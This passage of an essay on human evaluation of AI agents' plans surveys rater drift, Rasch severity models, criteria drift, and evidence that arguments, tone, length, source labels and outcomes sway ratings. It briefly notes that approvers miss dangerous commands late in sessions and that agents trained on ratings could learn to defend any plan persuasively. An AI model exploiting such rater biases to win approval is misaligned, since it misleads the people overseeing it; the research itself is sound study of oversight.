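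| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scores | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Second scores from a distracted rater | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Second scores from a rater who has become harsher | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Second scores from a rater who now cares about refunds | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The distracted rater's mistakes go in both directions, so their average stays at 4. The other two raters' averages fall to 3, so a developer who tracks only averages can't tell a rater who has become stricter from one who has started judging something else.

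Rater drift is a change over time in a rater's severity, consistency or criteria. When consistency drifts, the rater's momentary mistakes become larger or smaller, perhaps because the rater is tired or has had more practice. For example, a rater's repeated scores might typically differ by half a point in the first week and by a point and a half in the fourth. Detecting this kind of drift takes more than two rounds of scoring.

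### Repeated plans and agreed scores

The simplest check is to slip plans a rater has already scored back into the queue. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance of the momentary error. For the distracted rater, the squared differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the estimate is 0.25. If the rater has become harsher, the analyst should first subtract the average change from each difference, or the drift will inflate the estimate.

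The check fails if raters remember what they said before. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend showing at least 20 other items before repeating one, and repeating 15 to 20 items per rater. That many repeats is enough to catch a rater who answers at random, but not to make finer distinctions. A rater who is truly consistent 80 per cent of the time could easily score anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent on 20 repeats.

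Repeated items show whether a rater's scores have changed, but not whether the new scores are better. To find out, researchers use anchor items, whose scores experts have agreed on in advance. If a rater's scores on the anchors are half a point too low in March and correct in April, the rater has become more accurate.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Large examinations rarely have the same people mark the same scripts, so analysts estimate each rater's severity with a statistical model. The most common choice is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) gives it in this form:

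$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log odds that rater $j$ gives examinee $n$ a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on criterion $i$. $\theta_n$ is the examinee's proficiency, which for a plan would be its quality. $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to get a $k$ rather than a $k-1$.

The severity term, $\alpha_j$, has a minus sign because a severe rater is less likely to give high scores. All the terms are in units called logits, and one extra logit of severity multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 0.37. If an average rater is equally likely to give a plan a 4 or a 3, a rater who is one logit more severe will choose the 4 over the 3 only about 27 per cent of the time.

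The Council of Europe applies the model to 18 trained raters who marked essays in a foreign-language examination. Their severity ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits. Under the published cut-offs, an examinee at 2 logits on a criterion of average difficulty would be expected to get the second-highest of four levels from an average rater, the highest from the most lenient rater and the third-highest from the most severe. The model can correct for this by estimating the score a rater of average severity would have given.

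To look for drift, the analyst adds a term $\delta_{js}$ for how much more severe rater $j$ is in session $s$ than usual:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijks}}{P_{nij(k-1)s}} = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \delta_{js} - \tau_k$$

Linacre sets this up for 12 readers and eight grading sessions in *Essays.txt*, a help page for the software that fits these models. In that example, the sessions have no overall effect, so the analysis tests only for readers who change relative to the rest.

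If every rater becomes harsher by the same amount in June, the model may still estimate that the June plans are worse. A company that collects ratings for months while its agent improves could therefore see flat scores. Anchor items solve this problem because the company knows they haven't changed.

The model also produces fit statistics, which compare the scatter in a rater's scores with the scatter the model predicts. A value of 1 is normal, and a higher value means extra noise. Tracking this value over time can show whether a rater's consistency is changing. It is less useful for detecting whether the rater's criteria have changed, because a rater who has started to penalise nonrefundable tickets may just look erratic. To detect that change, the analyst would have to check whether scores fell only for plans with nonrefundable tickets.

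### How much do examiners drift?

Most of the evidence on drift comes from examinations. In one of the larger studies, Congdon and McQueen (2000) examined 16 raters who marked the writing of 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days. They fitted the Rasch model separately for each day and found significant changes in the same rater's severity, according to Park's *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (2011).

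With so many scripts, however, even a small change can be statistically significant. *The Analysis of Rater Effects* (Adams and Wu, 2010) uses data that Congdon and McQueen had described in 1997, apparently from the same exercise. Across all the days, the most and least severe raters were about 2.3 logits apart, nearly as much as the standard deviation of the pupils' ability (2.37). Each rater's severity had a standard error of about 0.03 logits. If the work was spread evenly over the week, a shift of roughly 0.2 logits between two days would have been statistically significant, though it is less than a tenth of the pupils' standard deviation. A script's mark could therefore depend much more on who marked it than on the day they did so.

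Drift matters more over longer periods. In *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009) studied the clinical skills examination for American doctors. They estimated how strict each rater was at one point and used the estimates to correct later scores. The corrections lost much of their value over months and sometimes became counterproductive. According to Park, they worked for one or two months and had stopped working by five or six. A developer who measures raters' strictness once and uses that to correct their scores for a year could make the scores worse.

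*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (Lamprianou, Tsagari and Kyriakou, 2020) followed the markers of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014, using one measure of severity and two of consistency. Neither severity nor consistency was stable for individual raters. As a group, the raters were more stable when most of them returned each year than when many newcomers joined. This is discouraging for anyone who recruits new raters for every project.

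Other studies have found very little drift. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report for England's National Assessment Agency, tracked markers of a national writing test through a series of checks in which they scored scripts that an expert panel had already marked. Most changes over the checks were not statistically significant. On the shorter writing task, experienced markers had become more lenient by a quarter of a mark and new markers by half a mark by the fifth check. Both groups had started too severe, so they were moving closer to the panel's marks.

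The markers in that study knew which scripts were checks on their work and that they could lose their jobs for failing them, so they may have been more careful than usual. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes a similar result from ordinary scoring. Raters became slightly harsher on short English answers, and on essays they became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed pupils' final scores by less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a testing company with an interest in stable scores, but the result is plausible because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel in a total.

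In Park's simulations, drift in raters' severity had a minimal effect on how accurately a model sorted essays into the right score categories, while drift in their ability to tell good essays from bad ones had a larger effect. This makes sense because a model can estimate a harsh rater's cut-offs and adjust for them, but it can't recover a distinction the rater didn't notice. A developer who uses raw scores is exposed to both kinds of drift, because nothing corrects for severity.

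Examiners also have training, a scoring guide and supervisors. People approving an agent's actions usually have none of these, and their judgment can change within a single session. The testers in Anthropic's study caught far fewer of the dangerous commands that appeared late in a session. This drop was much larger than any drift in the English writing test, although judging a command that appears without warning is very different from judging an essay.

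### When grading changes the criteria

People who grade language model outputs often work out what they want while grading, which Shankar and colleagues (2024) called "criteria drift". They observed that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that the grading itself helps them decide what those criteria are.

A rater might read ten travel plans and give most of them a 4. The eleventh plan offers to hold the tickets for a day before paying. The rater hadn't thought of that but realises it's a good idea, and from then on plans without it look worse. The first ten scores and the later ones no longer mean the same thing, even though the rating form hasn't changed.

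This kind of drift may be an improvement. The rater has learned something about what makes a plan sensible, and forcing the later scores to match the earlier ones would lose that. It is better to write down the new criterion and rescore the first ten plans. Otherwise, the standard applied to each plan depends on its place in the queue, and a reward model trained on the scores gets no information about why the standard differs.

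### Is disagreement an error or an opinion?

Most statistics for measuring agreement treat differences between raters as error, and so does much of the training of language models. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the usual practice as training the reward model to predict the majority's label, and removing or downweighting items that cause a lot of disagreement. Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment object that people have different values, so a majority label can erase a legitimate opinion. They argue that a model should represent the range of opinions or adapt to the individual.

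Repeated ratings help to settle how much of the disagreement could be opinion, because an opinion should still be there next week. The variance left over after accounting for plans and for general harshness has two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{pr} = \sigma^2_{\text{lasting}} + \sigma^2_{\text{momentary}}$$

Suppose the leftover variance is 0.60 and the average squared difference between a rater's first and second scores is 0.50. Half of that 0.50, or 0.25, is momentary variance, which leaves 0.35 of the 0.60 as lasting variance. More than half of what would count as error after a single round of scoring would therefore recur if the same raters scored again.

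The momentary part of a rating is hard to defend as anyone's point of view, but it may still contain some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone prefers A to B on three occasions out of four, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. However, they object that a person with no preference at all can produce the same pattern of scores.

### Testing whether ratings reflect preferences

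Ghafouri and colleagues take this idea from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers, which suggested that they had no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes. They distinguish them from genuine preferences, which can be more or less settled, from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time, and from measurement artifacts, such as a score from someone who misread the task.

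The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings from 100 people of how harmful various requests to an AI are. Both use 100-point scales. The researchers first found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent.

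Both percentages probably overstate the inconsistency. The prompts and replies were both identical in only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs. In most of the others, the person was scoring two different replies, and one may have been better. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, and according to the researchers, four of these pairs contain one request that is more harmful than the other. In one such pair, the first request asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps. A person who rates the second request 20 points higher is counted as inconsistent in the first analysis but correct in a later one.

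The better evidence is a set of 44 cases from PRISM in which a person rated the same model's identical reply to the same prompt more than once. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

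These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. The researchers selected cases whose scores differed by at least 15 points, and they don't say how many identical repeats got similar scores. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of a reason to have a preference about them. But someone who scores a greeting at 10 may have been annoyed by the rest of the conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what people were thinking and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

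The paper's most striking number is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. It rests on a different measure, which does not involve repeated ratings. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five rated prompts, the researchers calculated

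$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of a random set of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But a theme can contain both mild and serious requests, and a careful rater should give them different scores. Suppose two people rate five prompts about cruelty to animals and five harmless ones. Both give the harmless prompts a 10. The first gives every cruelty prompt a 90, for an inconsistency of 0. The second gives them 30, 30, 60, 90 and 90, depending on how graphic they are, for an inconsistency of about 0.8. Both might give the same scores next week, and the second person's scores tell us more about the prompts.

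Ghafouri and colleagues' results on inconsistency and harm ratings are hard to interpret. People with below-median inconsistency rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average, and a person's inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments are biased towards permissiveness, but people who rate nearly everything in a theme as very harmful may also have little room to vary their ratings within it.

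To measure the effect on verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm was above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 prompts. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The appendix that reports these counts does not give the total number of prompts. If there were about 91, the 17 changed verdicts make up 18.6 per cent. If there were about 150, they make up only 11 per cent, and 18.6 per cent would be the two counts added together, although the 11 come from keeping the inconsistent raters rather than removing them.

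Removing half the raters at random would also flip some labels, since a few prompts are always close to an even split, and the paper gives no such comparison. There is also no correct answer to check the new labels against. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves a reward model. The result shows that the choice of raters can change a safety label, but it is weak evidence that the filtered labels are better.

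Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that perfectly consistent raters may interpret the same criterion differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could give the same scores every time and pass any test based on repetition. The two readers of the Lisbon plan, one of whom cared about refunds and the other about coherence, would pass too. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

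### Plans can be wrong

Much of this argument concerns tastes and values, where a person's settled opinion may be all there is to measure. But some of a rater's beliefs about a plan are true or false, such as the belief that the weekend in Lisbon will cost more than £700.

A rater can repeat a judgment and still be wrong. The three raters who gave a 5 to the plan with hidden baggage fees would presumably give it a 5 again next month, so asking them again would not expose their shared error. A rater who had paid for a cabin bag in the meantime might drop from 5 to 2, and a filter that removes inconsistent raters would then remove the only one who had corrected the error.

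Plans may also be less prone to non-attitudes than greetings, because there is usually something to evaluate. The closest cases in PRISM are the four in which a user had asked for a piece of work. One user asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings, got advice on writing a cookbook, and scored that response 100 the first time and 50 the second. The researchers classified all four cases as constructed preferences. A plan with a clever route and a risky payment could easily get similarly different scores from the same rater, depending on which feature the rater noticed first.

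When two raters keep disagreeing about a plan, it helps to tell them both the relevant facts and ask again. If one rater approved the Lisbon plan only because of the advertised fare, that rater's score should fall once they learn about the baggage fee, and the disagreement came from an error. If both know that the tickets are nonrefundable and only one minds, they have different attitudes to risk. Averaging their scores would then hide a question the agent should have asked the traveler.

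## How far does the presentation of a plan change its rating?

Raters change their scores when they learn a relevant fact about a plan, but also when they read an argument that contains no new facts. For example, the agent that wrote the Lisbon plan could add that buying the tickets first "locks in the fare". The plan would be the same, but some raters would probably score it higher.

### Arguments for and against an answer

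Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this effect on everyday questions in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025). They took 50 questions from each of two common-sense tests, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, and kept the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was the bedroom. People rated one answer at a time, from 1 ("impossible") through 3 ("plausible") to 5 ("very likely").

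The researchers told GPT-4o, a language model, to write a short argument that each of the 200 answers was plausible and another that it was implausible, "no matter what". For the bedroom, one argument was that a bedroom is private and the other was that people often share one. Five people rated each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against it, and five with both, for a total of 3,000 new ratings. The researchers compared these with ratings of the same answers without any argument, which they had published in 2024.

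| Argument shown | Right answers, social | Right answers, general | Wrong answers, social | Wrong answers, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | −0.65 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by nearly half a point, and arguments against right answers lowered their ratings by more than a point. Surprisingly, arguments for right answers also lowered their ratings.

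Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people expect a speaker to say as much as the listener needs and no more. If someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers may infer that it is only plausible rather than obvious. In one question, a teacher who plays the piano explains a song to students in a "music room". After an argument that this was plausible because schools usually keep their pianos there, the average rating fell by a full point.

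The scale's wording may be a simpler explanation. Its middle point, 3, is labelled "plausible", so an argument that an answer is plausible could nudge people towards that rating. This would lower the ratings of right answers, which started at about 4.2, and raise those of wrong answers, which started at about 2.4. Both changes happened, but testing the idea would take a scale with different labels.

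Some of the change may also come from a difference in raters, because the ratings without arguments were given by different people in an earlier study. If the new raters were more reluctant to use the ends of the scale, right answers would have scored lower and wrong answers higher even without the arguments. Comparing the new ratings with each other avoids this problem. Averaged over the two tests, right answers scored 3.88 with an argument for them and 3.00 with an argument against them, while wrong answers scored 2.84 and 1.91. The direction of the argument therefore changed the rating by about 0.9 points in both cases, which is probably the most reliable figure in the study.

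An effect this large can reverse a ranking. On the social questions, wrong answers with an argument for them scored 2.81, slightly higher than right answers with an argument against them (2.72).

These answers were a few words long, and none of them was a plan. The raters also knew as much about bedrooms as anyone does. Someone who knows little about databases is less able to question an agent's explanation of how it will repair one, so explanations may well influence ratings of technical plans more. However, a plan contains more detail that a careful rater can check against the explanation.

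### Tone and length

The tone of an AI's response matters even when its content stays the same. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely a claim was to be true or how far they agreed with an opinion, both before and after reading an AI's response. Some responses included hedges such as "I'm not sure", some were neutral, and some included phrases such as "Undoubtedly".

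On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after a confident one. Deleting "I'm not sure" from a plan would therefore make it look more convincing than adding "undoubtedly" would.

Responses with more facts, citations and statistics moved people about 3.7 points further. Each response also moved them 0.15 points more than the one before it, so the last moved them about 3.5 points more than the first. They may have grown tired or come to trust the AI.

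Longer responses also tend to get higher ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that, after accounting for the prompt, the model and the response's position, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with a rating 1.93 points higher. These associations may not reflect a preference for length or formatting, since a longer response may simply be more useful. In the study by Palta and colleagues, an extra 20 words in an argument made a difference of less than a tenth of a point, although arguments were supposed to be no longer than two sentences. Testing whether raters reward length itself would require adding words to a plan without adding content.

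### Wording, anchors and the type of question

The best evidence on wording comes from a question about plans. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 American adults to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Some participants read that under the first programme "200 people will be saved", and others read that "400 people will die".

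On a six-point scale, where higher numbers meant a stronger preference for the risky programme, the averages were 2.85 for the first wording and 3.84 for the second. Three weeks later, each person read the same wording again, and the averages were 2.83 and 3.76. Asking raters the same question twice is a good way to find careless ones, but it would not have revealed the effect of the wording here because each person saw the same wording both times.

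The question describes its figures as exact. This weakens the defence that some of these participants took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the first programme sound better than it does in the other version.

Toubia and colleagues also replicated anchoring, in which people who first consider a high number go on to give higher estimates than people who first consider a low one. A rater who has just read a plan for a £2,000 weekend might find a £700 one cheap. Palta and colleagues use "anchoring" for a different finding, that the change in an answer's rating after an argument was about half a point lower for every extra point in its original rating. This can't be anchoring in the usual sense, since the original ratings came from other people. It may partly be chance, because if five raters happen to be too generous to an answer, the next five will probably score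 it lower.

Whether judges score plans or rank them can also affect which plan comes out ahead. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), judges scored advice about well-being on seven-point scales and also ranked it. In its second study, which used advice that people and models had edited, the rankings showed a different pattern from the scores.

| Plan | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
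| A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.67 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.00 |

Plan A has the higher average, but two of the three raters would choose plan B. A vote ignores how strongly each rater feels. If rater 3 gave plan B a 1 because it spends money without permission, the vote would hide a serious problem. With average scores, though, one very harsh rater can decide the result.

### Who supposedly wrote it

People tend to rate the same text lower when they think an AI wrote it. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated written advice that carried a human or AI label, regardless of who had written it. The average quality rating was 3.91 with the human label and 3.60 with the AI label, an effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores) of 0.26. Under either label, the advice a language model had written scored higher than the human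 advice, with an effect size of 0.53, about twice that of the label.

A flattering label can have a larger effect. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) covers financial advice, which is closer to a plan because it recommends what to do. The same AI advice got higher ratings for overall quality when it was labeled "Expert" than when it had no label, with an effect size of 0.47.

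Labels also affect people's judgments of bad reasoning. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested comments containing fallacies. Average trust was 0.76 points higher for comments labeled as human than for those labeled as AI, and comments labeled as human with AI assistance fell in between.

These effects may be smaller when someone approves an agent's plan, because everyone knows that an AI wrote it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. An AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. So the label probably matters more when evaluators compare agents' plans with human ones. When people compare agents, the name of a well-known model might also work like the "Expert" label.

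### Why agreement doesn't reveal the effect

Suppose three raters would give a plan scores of 2, 3 and 4, and a well-written explanation raises each score by one point, to 3, 4 and 5. The average rises by one point, but the differences between the raters stay the same. If the explanations raise every plan's scores equally, the intraclass correlations don't change either.

Agreement can even improve when the framing favours some plans over others. Suppose that the variance between plans is 0.30 and the error variance is 0.70, so one rater's score has a reliability of 0.30. Now half the plans, chosen at random, come with an argument for them and half with an argument against them. All the raters see the same argument for a given plan. If the direction of the argument makes a difference of 0.9 points, as it did for Palta and colleagues, it adds 0.45², or about 0.20, to the variance between plans.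 The apparent reliability becomes

$$\frac{0.30 + 0.20}{0.30 + 0.20 + 0.70} \approx 0.42$$

The raters look more reliable because they are all responding to the same arguments. If each rater instead saw one of the two arguments at random, the extra 0.20 would count as error, and reliability would fall to 0.30 / 1.20 = 0.25. Framing is a hidden facet in the first design, which means its effect can't be separated from the plan's. The second design makes that effect visible by varying the framing between raters. The experiments on tone, wording and labels likewise found their effects only because they showed more than one version.

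Averaging over more raters reduces the differences between them, but not the effect of a label they all see. The label effect therefore remains, even if it is much smaller than those differences to begin with. In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, it works out at less than 2 per cent of the variance. In the second, differences between raters made up 25.5 per cent of the variance in quality ratings.

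### When is an explanation a bias?

An explanation can also change a rating for good reasons. It may add a relevant fact or point out something the rater missed, such as that the Lisbon plan buys the tickets too early.

One way to tell whether an explanation is evidence about a plan is to ask whether it would have been different if the plan had been worse. In the study by Palta and colleagues, every answer got an argument for it and an argument against it, so the existence of an argument was not evidence about the answer. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the tone was unrelated to whether the AI was right, so people who discounted the hedged responses were responding to noise, although they had no way of knowing this. If an agent wrote "I'm not sure" mainly when its plans were likely to fail, people would be wrong to ignore the phrase.

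The same reasoning applies to labels. According to the paper on face evaluation, a source label supplies a category, not evidence about the item itself. That is fair, but a category can still be informative. If AI plans for a certain kind of task fail twice as often as human ones, a rater who can't check a plan has a good reason to mark it down when it is labeled as AI-made. That reason weakens as the rater learns more about the plan itself.

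A more practical test is whether explanations help people tell good plans from bad ones. By this standard, the arguments in the study by Palta and colleagues did harm. Without any argument, right answers scored about 1.85 points higher than wrong ones. The gap fell to 1.04 when each answer came with an argument for it, 1.10 with an argument against it, and 1.22 with both. (A smaller gap would matter less if the scores had also become less scattered, and the change of raters may account for some of the fall.)

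Some of the arguments that worked were poor. In one question, Riley has put a blanket over their arms to keep warm, and the right answer for what Riley needed to do first is to get a blanket from the closet. GPT-4o argued that this was implausible because Riley already had the blanket, so any fetching "must have already occurred". The question is about what Riley did earlier, so this is no objection to the answer, yet the average rating was 3.2 points lower with the argument than without it.

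Wu and colleagues found the opposite in their fact-checking task. After reading the AI's response, people judged 80.0 per cent of the claims correctly, up from 63.3 per cent. The AI was always right in this task, so being easily persuaded helped. Explanations of plans should also help if good plans tend to get more convincing explanations than bad ones. This benefit disappears if an agent can defend any plan equally well, and training agents on the ratings could make them better at doing so.

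### Knowing how it turned out

Knowing the outcome can affect how people judge the steps that led to it. This matters mainly when they review finished runs, and it is a separate problem from how the plan is presented.

The classic evidence is Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In the first of its five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a man with chest pain has a heart operation that 8 per cent of patients do not survive. The students read one version in which the operation succeeds and another in which the man dies. They knew the risks and were told to rate the quality of the thinking behind the decision. Across all the cases, they still rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

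Seven of the eight students asked afterwards said that outcomes shouldn't count, and the eighth was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher on average.

Medical cases leave room for doubt about what the doctor knew, so the third experiment used gambles with stated odds. A man turns down a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated this choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They even took account of what would have happened otherwise. When he chose the certain $200, they gave him 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. (The order of the cases made no difference.)

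Some participants had seen both versions of a case and remembered their first answer, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect size was 0.77 when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the doctor had.

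In this replication, most people said that the outcome should count when judging the decision, and only 44 said that it definitely or probably should not. Many of the others may have rated how well the decision turned out instead of how good it was. However, the 44 also rated the decision higher when it turned out well, with an effect size of 0.64. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so we can't tell from this study whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

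Toubia and colleagues found average ratings of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure, and a similar gap when the same people answered again about four weeks later. In their version, the risk of death was 8 per cent in the successful case and 2 per cent in the failed one. People therefore gave the safer decision the lower rating, so the bias is probably larger than the gap in ratings.

Outcome bias does not appear in every setting. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tested whether outcomes that depend on chance affect people's judgments of how ethical a decision was, and its main preregistered analysis did not reproduce the original effect. Evidence of outcome bias is much stronger for ratings of whether a decision was correct, which are more similar to ratings of plans.

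Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be legitimate evidence when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew, or when the judge can learn something about the odds from it. Suppose a rater learns that the Lisbon trip cost £790 because of baggage fees. The agent could have looked up those fees before buying the tickets, so the plan was flawed and the rater should lower its score. If the trip instead went over budget because a storm closed the airport and the travelers had to pay for an extra night, the score should stay the same.

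## Do plans that people find sensible turn out to work?

Checking whether raters are right requires carrying out the plans, or at least comparing them with a better standard than the raters' opinions. This is expensive, so few studies have done it. One covers everyday errands, and most of the others cover research ideas, which are plans for experiments.

### Trusting an assistant with errands

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early and fairly weak language model. The assistant planned six tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights, and then carried them out in a simulation. For each plan, people answered yes or no to whether they trusted that executing it could give a correct outcome. About half could edit the plans, and about half could step in while the assistant was working.

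The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5 and called a person's trust "calibrated" if the person trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. Among people who could not edit the plans, 3% to 21% had calibrated trust on each of the three tasks with flawed plans, compared with 81% to 97% on each of the three with sound plans.

People trusted most plans whether they were sound or flawed, so these numbers make them look like excellent judges of sound plans and terrible judges of flawed ones. The published figures imply that they trusted both kinds about 87 per cent of the time. Across the whole study, the rank correlation between trust and plan quality was 0.056.

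Some of the flaws were easy to miss. In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions in a single step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it never completed the task with the unedited plan. A tutorial had explained the format, but the plan would have looked fine to anyone who had forgotten it.

The flawed plans were also for the three tasks that nine people in a pilot study had considered riskiest, so the study can't separate people's reactions to the flaws from their reactions to the risk. However, people who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less, so the risk probably made people warier of the flawed plans. They still trusted the flawed plans as often as the sound ones.

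Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. The average quality of the currency plan rose from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, but all three sound plans got worse. (They already had the highest possible score, so they couldn't improve.) For a task about setting alarms, the assistant got the right result 95 per cent of the time when people had no control and 75 per cent when they could edit only the plan.

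### Research ideas before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested ideas that experts had already rated in an earlier study. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, some written by researchers and the rest by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 other researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the results without knowing which ideas had come from AI.

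| Score from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Ratings of effectiveness fell by 1.88 points for the 24 AI ideas and by 0.05 points for the 19 human ones. The AI ideas went from clearly ahead to slightly behind, although the final difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the AI ideas fell further is much stronger than the evidence that they ended up behind.

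Scores often fall when people carry out only the highest-rated ideas, because some of those ideas just happened to get generous raters. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random within the topics each researcher had chosen.

A better explanation is that many of the first raters assumed the experiments would succeed and rated how good the paper would be in that case. They also rarely examined the details of the experiments. One AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six others included studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic tests to save time and money. Leaving these six out did not change the conclusions.

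Average scores fell, and the first ratings were also a poor guide to how the ideas would rank afterwards. The correlation between effectiveness ratings before and after was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For overall scores, it was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. Excitement ratings for AI ideas had a correlation of −0.32, so the ideas that seemed most exciting at first tended to rank lower on excitement afterwards.

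These correlations are very uncertain. With 24 ideas, an observed value of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement among reviewers also pulls a correlation towards zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho_{\text{before}} \times \rho_{\text{after}}}$$

Here each $\rho$ is the reliability of the reviewers' average score. If both were 0.6, about what three NIH grant reviewers achieved, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.3. The observed correlation may therefore be weak partly because the scores are noisy, and not only because ideas turned out differently than expected.

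Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable. Their ideas might work better when tried, or might only sound better. The final scores are also reviewers' opinions, though these reviewers had seen the results.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used a more objective outcome. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which one had won on more benchmarks. Twenty-five experts, five for each of five topics, made predictions for 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each.

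The majority vote of the five experts was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), no better than tossing a coin. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up older papers, was right for 29 (64.4 per cent). Even picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers gives only 60 per cent.

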